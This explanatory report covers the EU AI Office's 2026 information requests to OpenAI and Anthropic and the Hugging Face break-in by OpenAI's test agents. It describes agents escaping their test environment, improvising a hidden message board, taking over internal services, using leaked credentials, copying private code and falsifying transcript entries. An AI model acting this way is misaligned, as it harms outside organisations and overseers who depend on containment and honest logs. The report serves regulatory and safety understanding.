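# The OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity-test incidents behind the EU AI Office's October 2026 information requests

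## Cybersecurity tests of AI agents and the EU rules that apply to their makers

In October 2026 it became public that the European Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, the American makers of ChatGPT and Claude respectively, for information about incidents during their own tests. Each company had been measuring how well its models could break into computer systems. In both cases, AI agents escaped the closed-off systems meant to contain them and entered the computers of outside organisations. The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, and had held its enforcement powers for about two months when the requests became known.

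### Agents and hacking tests

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a command line or a browser. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command. One task can take hundreds of these steps, often with nobody approving each one. The EU's AI Act does not define "agent". The European Commission's FAQ on the Act loosely describes an agent as something that takes in information from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment. The Commission adds that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose AI model, so the Act's rules for models apply to agents too.

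AI laboratories test agents on hacking because an agent that finds a flaw in a widely used program can help the program's maintainers repair it or help a criminal exploit it. Before releasing a model, a company wants to know how much it would help the criminal. Written questions about computer security measure this poorly because breaking into a system is mostly trial and error. Evaluators therefore give the agent a target, such as a server with a deliberate weakness or a small imitation of a company network, and a goal they can check automatically. The goal is often to read a hidden piece of text that the agent can reach only after breaking in. The agent's score is the share of targets on which it succeeds.

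Companies also have a legal reason to run these tests. Recital 114 in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, calls for model evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model), especially before a model first goes on the market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists both cyber offence and loss of control among the large-scale harms that makers of the most advanced models must address. Both categories cover a hacking agent that leaves its test environment.

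The test environment is meant to confine the agent's attacks to targets that the testers own. It is usually a set of virtual machines with no internet access, or with limited, supervised access. This isolation is partly for fair measurement, because an agent with an open connection could look up the solution. It is mainly for safety, because the testers have told the agent to break into systems, and a command that is harmless on a practice server may be a crime when run against someone else's server.

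Some of these tests use a model whose usual refusals the company has reduced. Companies train their commercial models to decline requests for help with an attack, and many add filters that block such requests. A model that refuses a test task scores zero even if it has the skill to complete it. An attacker, however, may find a way around the refusals, or steal the model and remove them, so evaluators who want to know the worst case test a version that refuses less. This version lacks one layer of protection while it is attacking computers, and the test environment and the people monitoring it have to make up for that.

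### The AI Office and the models it supervises

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is dated 13 June 2024 and was amended by a regulation of 8 July 2026, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation. Much of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers the models underneath those products, and the AI Office supervises the companies that provide those models.

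The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. *Article 3* of the Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. This explains a small confusion in accounts of the 2026 requests. The law gives the power to request information to the Commission, but the staff who use it work in the AI Office.

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, an exception that matters a good deal for tests. The heavier duties apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Systemic risk means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the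 most advanced models and whose effects on public safety, health, fundamental rights or society can spread at scale.

The law presumes that a model belongs in that category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. That is a hundred times the 10^23 at which the Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the higher threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The factors it considers include the model's autonomy and use of tools, so agentic ability can affect which providers fall under the stricter rules.

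A company can contest the classification with evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Pointing to safeguards will generally not work, because the Commission's view is that a model with safeguards still presents a systemic risk, even if they make that risk acceptable. Evaluators who reduce a model's refusals for a test reason similarly, since they also want to know what the model could do without its protections.

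### The four duties of Article 55

Providers of models with systemic risk have four duties beyond those of other model makers, listed in *Article 55*, an unofficial copy of the provision on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The first is to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing that the provider must document. The second is to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that may stem from the model's development, sale or use.

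The third duty is to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. Article 3 defines a serious incident by its results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

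That list does not include an agent's intrusion into another company's servers, but an intrusion would count if it led to one of the listed harms, of which serious harm to property seems the most likely. The European Commission reads the reporting duty more broadly than the definition. In its view, providers must also report serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems. It is unclear from the wording whether "cyberattacks" includes attacks by a model or only attacks on one. The Commission bases its reading partly on the duty to protect the model, which suggests only attacks on a model, and partly on the duty to mitigate systemic risks, which leaves room for attacks by one.

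The fourth duty is to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Commission says this duty guards against unauthorised access, theft and leaks, so it mainly concerns intrusion by outsiders. An agent's escape fits better under the second duty, though a weakness in a company's network could plausibly raise questions under both.

### What the Code of Practice adds

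Article 55 is brief, and a company could reasonably ask what "adequate" or "state of the art" means at a given time. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives more detail. Independent experts wrote it, and companies may choose whether to sign it. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the one on safety and security is only for those with Article 55 duties. The title page of the safety and security chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the working group chairs.

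The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories, without the limit it notes for xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. A company that signs the whole Code commits to deciding in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept, and to using that decision to determine whether to go on developing, selling or using a model. It promises safety measures throughout the model's life and security measures for the model and its infrastructure. It also agrees to report each model's risks to the regulator before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies must carry out the full risk-management process around major deployment decisions, such as a new release in the EU or a significant update.

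The Code replaces "without undue delay" with a timetable for reporting incidents. Signatories must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The reports must cover the chain of events, the people or organisations affected, the model's role and the root cause. Signatories must also look for incidents they might otherwise miss, by following press coverage and research and by giving outsiders a clear way to notify them.

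Under Article 55, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not settle whether the provider has obeyed the law. Only following a harmonised European standard, a formal technical norm, would give the provider a legal presumption of compliance. When the European Commission invited companies to sign, it promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, which makes supervision more predictable for them. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the same duties.

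### Two dates

The duties for providers of general-purpose models, including those in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Both dates follow from Article 113. An unofficial copy, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, lists the chapter on general-purpose models among the parts that took effect early. It does not list the chapter with the investigative powers, which therefore took effect on the general date of 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows both dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

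A provider that neglected an Article 55 duty in the spring of 2026 was therefore already breaking the law, although the AI Office could not yet formally demand its documents. However, models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission treats all versions that a provider builds from the same large pre-training run as one model. A product released under a new name in 2026 may still have the later deadline, and outsiders may be unable to tell because the answer can depend on unpublished details of the training.

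During the year between the two dates, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks the office's first choice and says the office may use its formal powers where the talks "are not sufficient". A formal letter would therefore suggest that the talks had left something unresolved.

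### How a request for information works

The formal letter has its basis in Article 91. The European Commission's text of *Article 91*, which follows the EUR-Lex version of 27 July 2026, sets out this procedure:

1. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. This step is optional, and the Commission can send a request without it.
2. The Commission addresses the request to the provider of the model. It may ask for the documents that the provider has drawn up under Article 55 and under Article 53, which covers all general-purpose models, or for any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.
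3. The letter must give its legal basis and its purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
4. The provider or its representative must supply the information. Lawyers may answer for a company, but the company remains fully responsible for what they send.

The Commission can request information it needs to check compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. A request is therefore not an accusation, and it comes before any formal proceedings. The article sets no minimum or maximum deadline and does not require anyone to publish the request.

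A request can also start with the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment on 1 June 2026. Members serve for two years and may not work for an AI provider or hold a contract with one that could affect their independence. The panel cannot write to a company itself. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the member leading a task, called the rapporteur, may ask the AI Office to request information from a provider if at least a third of the panel agrees, or 20 people when all seats are full. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, taking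 due account of trade secrets, and must give reasons if it refuses. If the Commission sends the request, only the rapporteur and the experts assigned to the same task may see the answer.

The panel's other instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. According to Recital 163, in the copy kept by DATUREX, the experts can issue one if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level or that it meets the criteria for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 on a full panel. The AI Office must then decide, again within two weeks, whether to use its powers, the mildest of which is a request for information. It may also close the alert without acting.

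The panel met in special session on 9 October 2026. According to the European Commission, the subjects were incidents of loss of control of models, monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

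## What the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic

Nobody has published the AI Office's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic. Public information about them comes from Commission officials, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and journalists citing unnamed sources. They all say that both companies received requests for information, but they disagree about when the letters went out and how much they concerned the break-ins.

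### Talks in July, letters in August

On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them privately about the incidents before going public. Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quoted one official as saying that the companies would send more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

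The AI Office could not follow up formally until it had its new powers. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, said that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*.

The first formal letters are dated 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who probably saw some of them because his firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. The phrase presumably comes from other EU laws, such as the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and lets the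 Commission ask for information by either "simple request" or formal decision. The AI Act does not make this distinction, and a provider that receives a request under Article 91 must answer it.

From the letters, Mätzler infers what the AI Office expects a provider to have done by now:

- checked whether its model counts as general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk;
- written the required documentation;
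- appointed a representative;
- signed the Code of Practice, or complied with its three chapters in some other way.

Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly belong to this group, so if they received the August letter, it would have included those questions.

A Commission spokesman confirmed within two days that the requests had been sent. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August for the regulatory news service MLex that they had gone to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Borak called the requests the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act and noted that they followed hacking incidents involving models from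 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. This timing does not show that the incidents caused the requests, since the AI Office had waited a year for these powers and would probably have sent a first round of questions anyway.

The figure of 30 companies is also a poor guide to how many had to answer questions on security. Virkkunen described the August requests in an interview that the consultancy Nemko summarised on 9 September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) distinguishes security requests to selected developers of the most advanced models from copyright requests to more than 30 companies. The copyright requests covered the public summary of training content that the Act requires. Mätzler describes one kind of letter, with additional questions for some recipients. The two accounts are compatible if the AI Office sent a common set of questions to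 everyone and the security questions only to a smaller group.

The Commission did not say who was in that smaller group. The news outlet Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral, but none replied before publication. According to Nemko Digital, Virkkunen said the requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers in recent months.

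That explanation makes it harder to say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the August recipients. Both had been talking to the Commission about their incidents since at least July, so they could have been among the developers it left out. According to *More than 30 AI companies were covered by the European Commission's first inspections*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, the Commission confirmed recent contacts with both companies about their models' cybersecurity risks. The Commission did not say whether either was on the list of more than 30 companies.

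### Virkkunen names the two companies

Six weeks later, Virkkunen named them, telling the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a regional newspaper's copy of the dpa report, is timestamped 15:11 on 9 October, so the letters had gone out by then.

Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), a longer version published in Switzerland three days later, reports that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests for further information. Virkkunen did not name them. It adds that the Commission had earlier confirmed requests to more than 30 unnamed companies about possible copyright infringement as well as safety.

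Virkkunen also said in the interview that warnings from some people in the industry that AI might one day wipe out humanity could be part of companies' marketing. But she said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She saw a clear danger that competitive pressure would lead companies to release products they had not tested enough. She said the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, but that biological weapons and use by terrorists were more serious risks that could come later.

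On the same day, Virkkunen opened the special meeting of the Scientific Panel. She told its members that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, an article by Constantin (2026) on the technology site The Next Web. She also mentioned incidents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators had lost control of agents, according to *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. Virkkunen has publicly identified only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the requests, and it is unknown whether Google and Meta also had to answer.

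In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she mentioned the requests but did not name any company. She said the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests on "issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), by Luca Bertuzzi, made the link to the incidents explicit that morning. It described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. As Constantin relays the report, the AI Office sent the formal letters because it had judged the documents both companies had already provided voluntarily to be insufficient. Constantin adds that The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

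The claim about the documents is plausible because a Commission official had said in July that more information was coming from both companies, and the AI Office's stated policy is to use its formal powers where talks are not enough. It is unclear which documents the companies sent. They may have been accounts of the incidents, or general papers on risk management like those the AI Office had been receiving from providers since 2025. Calling the documents "insufficient" also doesn't establish that the companies failed to comply, since a company can comply and still send too little for the AI Office to assess its compliance.

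### Security, external evaluation and monitoring

Nemko Digital's summary from September and Virkkunen's statements from October list the same three subjects, with one difference in how they describe the first.

In the September version, security means protection against theft. The Commission wanted to know whether the laboratories had adequate cybersecurity and physical safeguards for their models, and what they did to prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. In the version Virkkunen gave the Scientific Panel, security includes whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A company can guard its model's parameters closely against theft but leave a gap in the network around a test that lets the model escape.

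Only the question about escape describes what happened in the summer. Part of the answer was already public, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that a model had reached outside systems during a test. A useful reply would therefore have to cover what the company had changed since, and whether the same weakness existed in its other test environments. Virkkunen's phrase, as Constantin reports it, could also cover a model working outside tests, either inside a company's own network or for a customer.

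The Commission asked what access the laboratories give to outside evaluators and how they follow up those evaluators' safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital. The answers about follow-up may be more revealing, since a company can invite outside testers and then release the model without fixing the weaknesses they find. An outside evaluator could also check a company's claim that its test environment is closed, which is hard to do from published documents. But outside evaluation also creates more places where an agent can escape. Virkkunen's list of incidents for the panel included some at independent evaluators, if Punto Informatico's account is right.

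Monitoring concerns how people use a model after its public release. It may let a provider notice a customer directing an agent at somebody else's servers. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic did not start with a customer, so monitoring has little direct connection to them. It relates more to the concern about undertested products that Virkkunen described to dpa. The same methods could help a company notice its own test agent doing something it shouldn't, but no public account reports that the AI Office asked about monitoring during tests.

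The three subjects look more like a general check on the makers of advanced models than an inquiry into two break-ins, because the AI Office could have put the same questions to a laboratory that had never had an incident.

### Questions about the break-ins

On Friday 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission had wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had hit any organisations based in the EU. The Next Web relayed this two days later in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

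The question about EU-based organisations is legally useful because Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level. The Commission's case would be easier to make if an agent had entered a European company's computers. The Commission seems to have concluded by October that the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, affected the EU market. Punto Informatico, citing Euronews, reports that an unnamed official gave the attack as an example of an escape that had such an effect. But an attack can affect the EU market even if the victim is based elsewhere, and the Commission may also have wanted to know about other victims.

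For OpenAI, the public record consists of the three general subjects and the two questions Bloomberg reported. No public question mentions the Hugging Face attack by name, the model involved or how OpenAI set up its test. The record also doesn't show whether the AI Office asked when OpenAI noticed the breach, which would be relevant to the duty to report serious incidents.

The record for Anthropic is the same. Bloomberg's sources spoke of both companies together, and no account separates the questions about the three organisations that Anthropic's model entered from those about OpenAI's case. The two letters may have been identical, or each may have contained a long list of questions about one incident. The AI Office's deadlines are also unknown, although both companies had replied by 4 December.

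### Whether the letters date from August or October

The published accounts partly support two versions of events. In one, OpenAI and Anthropic received their only letters in August, as part of a worldwide round of questions, and Virkkunen disclosed their names in October. In the other, the AI Office singled out the two companies because of what their agents did and sent them new letters in October.

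Virkkunen's statements mostly suggest that the requests were sent in August. The subjects she listed in October match those she had described by early September. She told the panel about the "first" requests, which Mätzler dates to 24 August. Inside IT's version of the dpa report also presents her remarks as naming the recipients of requests that the Commission had already confirmed sending.

The evidence for the October date comes largely from reporting published in December. Stanciuc writes that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, attributing the content of the questions to Bloomberg's sources but not clearly attributing the date to them. The sentence links to The Next Web's own article of 17 October, so October could be when the requests became public rather than when the Commission sent them.

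The content of the questions is better evidence for a later letter, because no description of the August round mentions a request for details of a particular breach or the location of its victims. Virkkunen's explanation for leaving some developers out is also consistent with a later letter. The Commission may have left out OpenAI and Anthropic in August because it was already talking to them, then found their documents insufficient, as Euronews reported, and written to them formally. It could have sent that letter at any time between late August and 9 October, when dpa published the names.

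The evidence best fits two rounds of questions. The October speeches very probably describe the first, in August. The questions about the break-ins probably came in a separate, later letter, which may or may not date from October. OpenAI and Anthropic likely received the general questions in August, given the companies' size and the Article 55 questions, but this is less certain. The Commission declined to confirm it at the time, and Virkkunen gave no date when she named the two companies. A single September letter to each company, covering both the general subjects and the incidents, would also fit most of what is known.

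### How the press described the requests

Some outlets went further than their sources. Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, on the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, reported that the AI Office was demanding detailed information on security incidents in cybersecurity tests. That is more specific than anything Virkkunen is known to have said about the letters, since she listed subjects and not incidents. It may well have been right, because it agrees with what Bloomberg's sources said in December. But the headline links both companies to the Hugging Face attack, and a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic was involved, when only OpenAI's agents took part.

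Punto Informatico's report has more serious problems. It says Virkkunen confirmed in Dublin that an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI had begun. Constantin, who quotes the speech, notes that Virkkunen named neither company in it, and the relevant passage is about requests for information, not an investigation. Punto Informatico seems to have merged the speech with that day's Euronews article, which named both companies.

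The Italian article also says that the AI Office sent its requests on the advice of the Scientific Panel. This is very unlikely for the requests Virkkunen described, because she told the panel about them in her opening remarks on 9 October, before that day's discussion, and the first letters were by then more than six weeks old. The panel had existed since June and could have recommended questions over the summer, but the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page does not mention requests to companies among the subjects of the October meeting. Advice from that meeting could still have influenced any letter sent later in October.

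The most common overstatement was the word "investigation". It is defensible in everyday English, because the AI Office was gathering facts about two companies and requests for information are among the AI Act's investigative tools. Euronews wrote that the EU "is investigating", which can be read in that sense. Punto Informatico's headline turned this into the Commission opening an investigation, which sounds like formal proceedings, a later step that requires an official decision. In August, the Ukrainian article had similarly called the requests "inspections" in its headline, although its text quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that the matter was at the stage of requests for information and that dialogue with the companies continued.

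The dpa headline in the Rhein-Zeitung, that Brussels was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic, was more accurate and remained so eight weeks later. When Bloomberg reported in December that formal proceedings were in preparation, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc.

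## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had placed the agents in a test environment without direct internet access and told them to attack practice targets. It did not realise they had attacked a real business until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July and published a detailed technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reports what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced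 AI. The August publications corrected the earlier ones on several points, including why the agents chose Hugging Face.

### Hugging Face and the ExploitGym test

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models, datasets and small applications. Many of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them. The company had 18 million individual users and 200,000 business customers in early September, when the chipmaker Nvidia announced it would buy Hugging Face for $13 billion, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji to* (2026). Customers also keep private data on the site, and other companies build products on the models they download from it. An intruder who altered a popular model could therefore do harm far beyond Hugging Face.

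The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a specific weakness, which the agent must use to obtain hidden text called a flag. OpenAI ran the test on its own computers. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running it, according to the technical timeline that Hugging Face published in late July. The security expert Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

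Some of the tasks are probably impossible. No OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22 percent, according to OpenAI's technical report. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent cannot be solved as intended, according to Wijk and colleagues. That estimate may be too high, but OpenAI's scoring accepted any correct flag, however the agent obtained it, so some of the tasks that OpenAI counts as solved may also be impossible to solve as intended.

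The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to persist with hard tasks and collaborate with other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model ran about 95 percent of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5 percent. In its first disclosure, OpenAI called the research model "pre-release", which suggested that it would be released. A week later, OpenAI added that it had never intended to release the model. The correction could matter legally because the AI Act has an exception for research models.

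For the test, OpenAI had reduced both models' refusals and switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products.

### Warning signs from May to early July

OpenAI's agents had first got out of their training environment two months earlier. The company meant most agents in its training runs to work alone, but they all had access to a shared internal service for installing software. On 12 May, one agent left a note there asking others for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the open internet.

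On that day, more than six weeks before the July attack, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that connects this with the attack.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the OpenAI summary that accompanied the technical report. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom the team told or what it did next.

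A clearer warning came in June, after agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the shared service on the 26th. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity the next day, and responders traced it to that run and the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. Agents kept using the service heavily for another week, until it failed under the load on 4 July.

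The failure set off another alert, and on 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The responders took the service offline, removed the shared credentials and brought up a rebuilt version. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

OpenAI explains the restart by saying that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This excuses the leaders more than the company, because responders had identified the board eight days before the July alert, but the information had not reached the people who needed it.

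OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its summary published the same day that they "should have". The summary's wording is fairer, because by 5 July OpenAI's staff had seen unauthorised internet access, coordination between agents and the takeover of an internal service, and had linked the coordination to the test that the company restarted two days later.

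### The break-in

Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. They began leaving each other messages again. The main new message board opened at around 23:00 that evening, when an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help. On 9 July agents took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, which gave them a base outside OpenAI's network. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

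On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, agents used the credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain internal files. By about 16:00 UTC one agent was running its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to more than one of the company's clusters (groups of machines that work together).

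A large share of the agents stopped at the same time, around 01:30 on 12 July. By then, all eleven agents that the investigators' analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators had ended. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped together, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. The attack slowed but continued without its main coordinators, and nearly a day later the remaining agents were still copying Hugging Face's private source code.

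Hugging Face cut off the last agents on 13 July. Its *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, as quoted by skybrian, describes "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", which fits OpenAI's dates. Some accounts of the attack give four and a half days, a figure from Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The longer period includes the preparations on other companies' systems.

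The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That is about 44 percent of the 17,600 actions counted, although the article describes it as most of the work. The true total is probably higher, since Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered from logs.

### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI, the agents:

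- ran commands on 41 of the production servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and took full control of at least one underlying machine;
- gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster and a privileged foothold in another;
- downloaded four private code repositories;
- collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts, databases and staff messaging system.

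One agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never went into the product.

Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested they held material from ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym, and had read some technical records of search queries. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, or with the software packages it publishes. However, OpenAI reports that agents copied some private data into public datasets on Hugging Face, encrypting it in at least one case. Outsiders could in principle have downloaded this data.

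In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI wrote that the agents had also entered four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the same incident, using exposed credentials. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI did not name the services in that update, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether any victim was in the EU, which the AI Office reportedly wanted to know.

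### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself from a pattern in its security signals, which its monitoring software sorts using a language model. The company replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the incident to law enforcement.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked them. The filters could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines.

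OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public notice, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had accessed its data. Around midday UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Over the next few hours, agents there read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of a cluster. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI says none of this affected its products or customer data.

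On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and that an OpenAI address appeared in its records of the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Commission officials later said that the company had briefed them privately first, which left it about a day to do so.

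In that first disclosure, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the alert on 19 July, which concerned later activity in OpenAI's own network, six days after Hugging Face had ended the break-in. But a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI invited the outside investigators in while its own inquiry was under way, and they visited three times between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. From a sample of messages, they estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

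The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their text. They write that, apart from the removals they mark, it cut nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their editing decisions.

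OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI set the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and OpenAI's response. The investigators therefore neither confirmed nor disputed OpenAI's account of the warning signs in May or of how it found the attack.

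The main weakness in the investigation is that the three investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, too long for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but could not rule it out.

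Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, unless their transcripts came from a different set of logs.

### What the figure of 700 agents counts

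The investigators found that about 700 agents took part in the attack at some point. Each agent was a separate run, and almost all were copies of the same two models. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of runs, each with its own task and test environment. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, including the 700 or so that joined the attack.

The agents that "joined" the attack were involved to very different degrees. The count treats an agent that developed a new way into Hugging Face's servers the same as one that used a method from the board to download a private file, and some agents may have taken part only briefly. The number is also a poor guide to how many attackers Hugging Face could see. Its staff reconstructed the agents' actions and described them as the work of a single autonomous agent.

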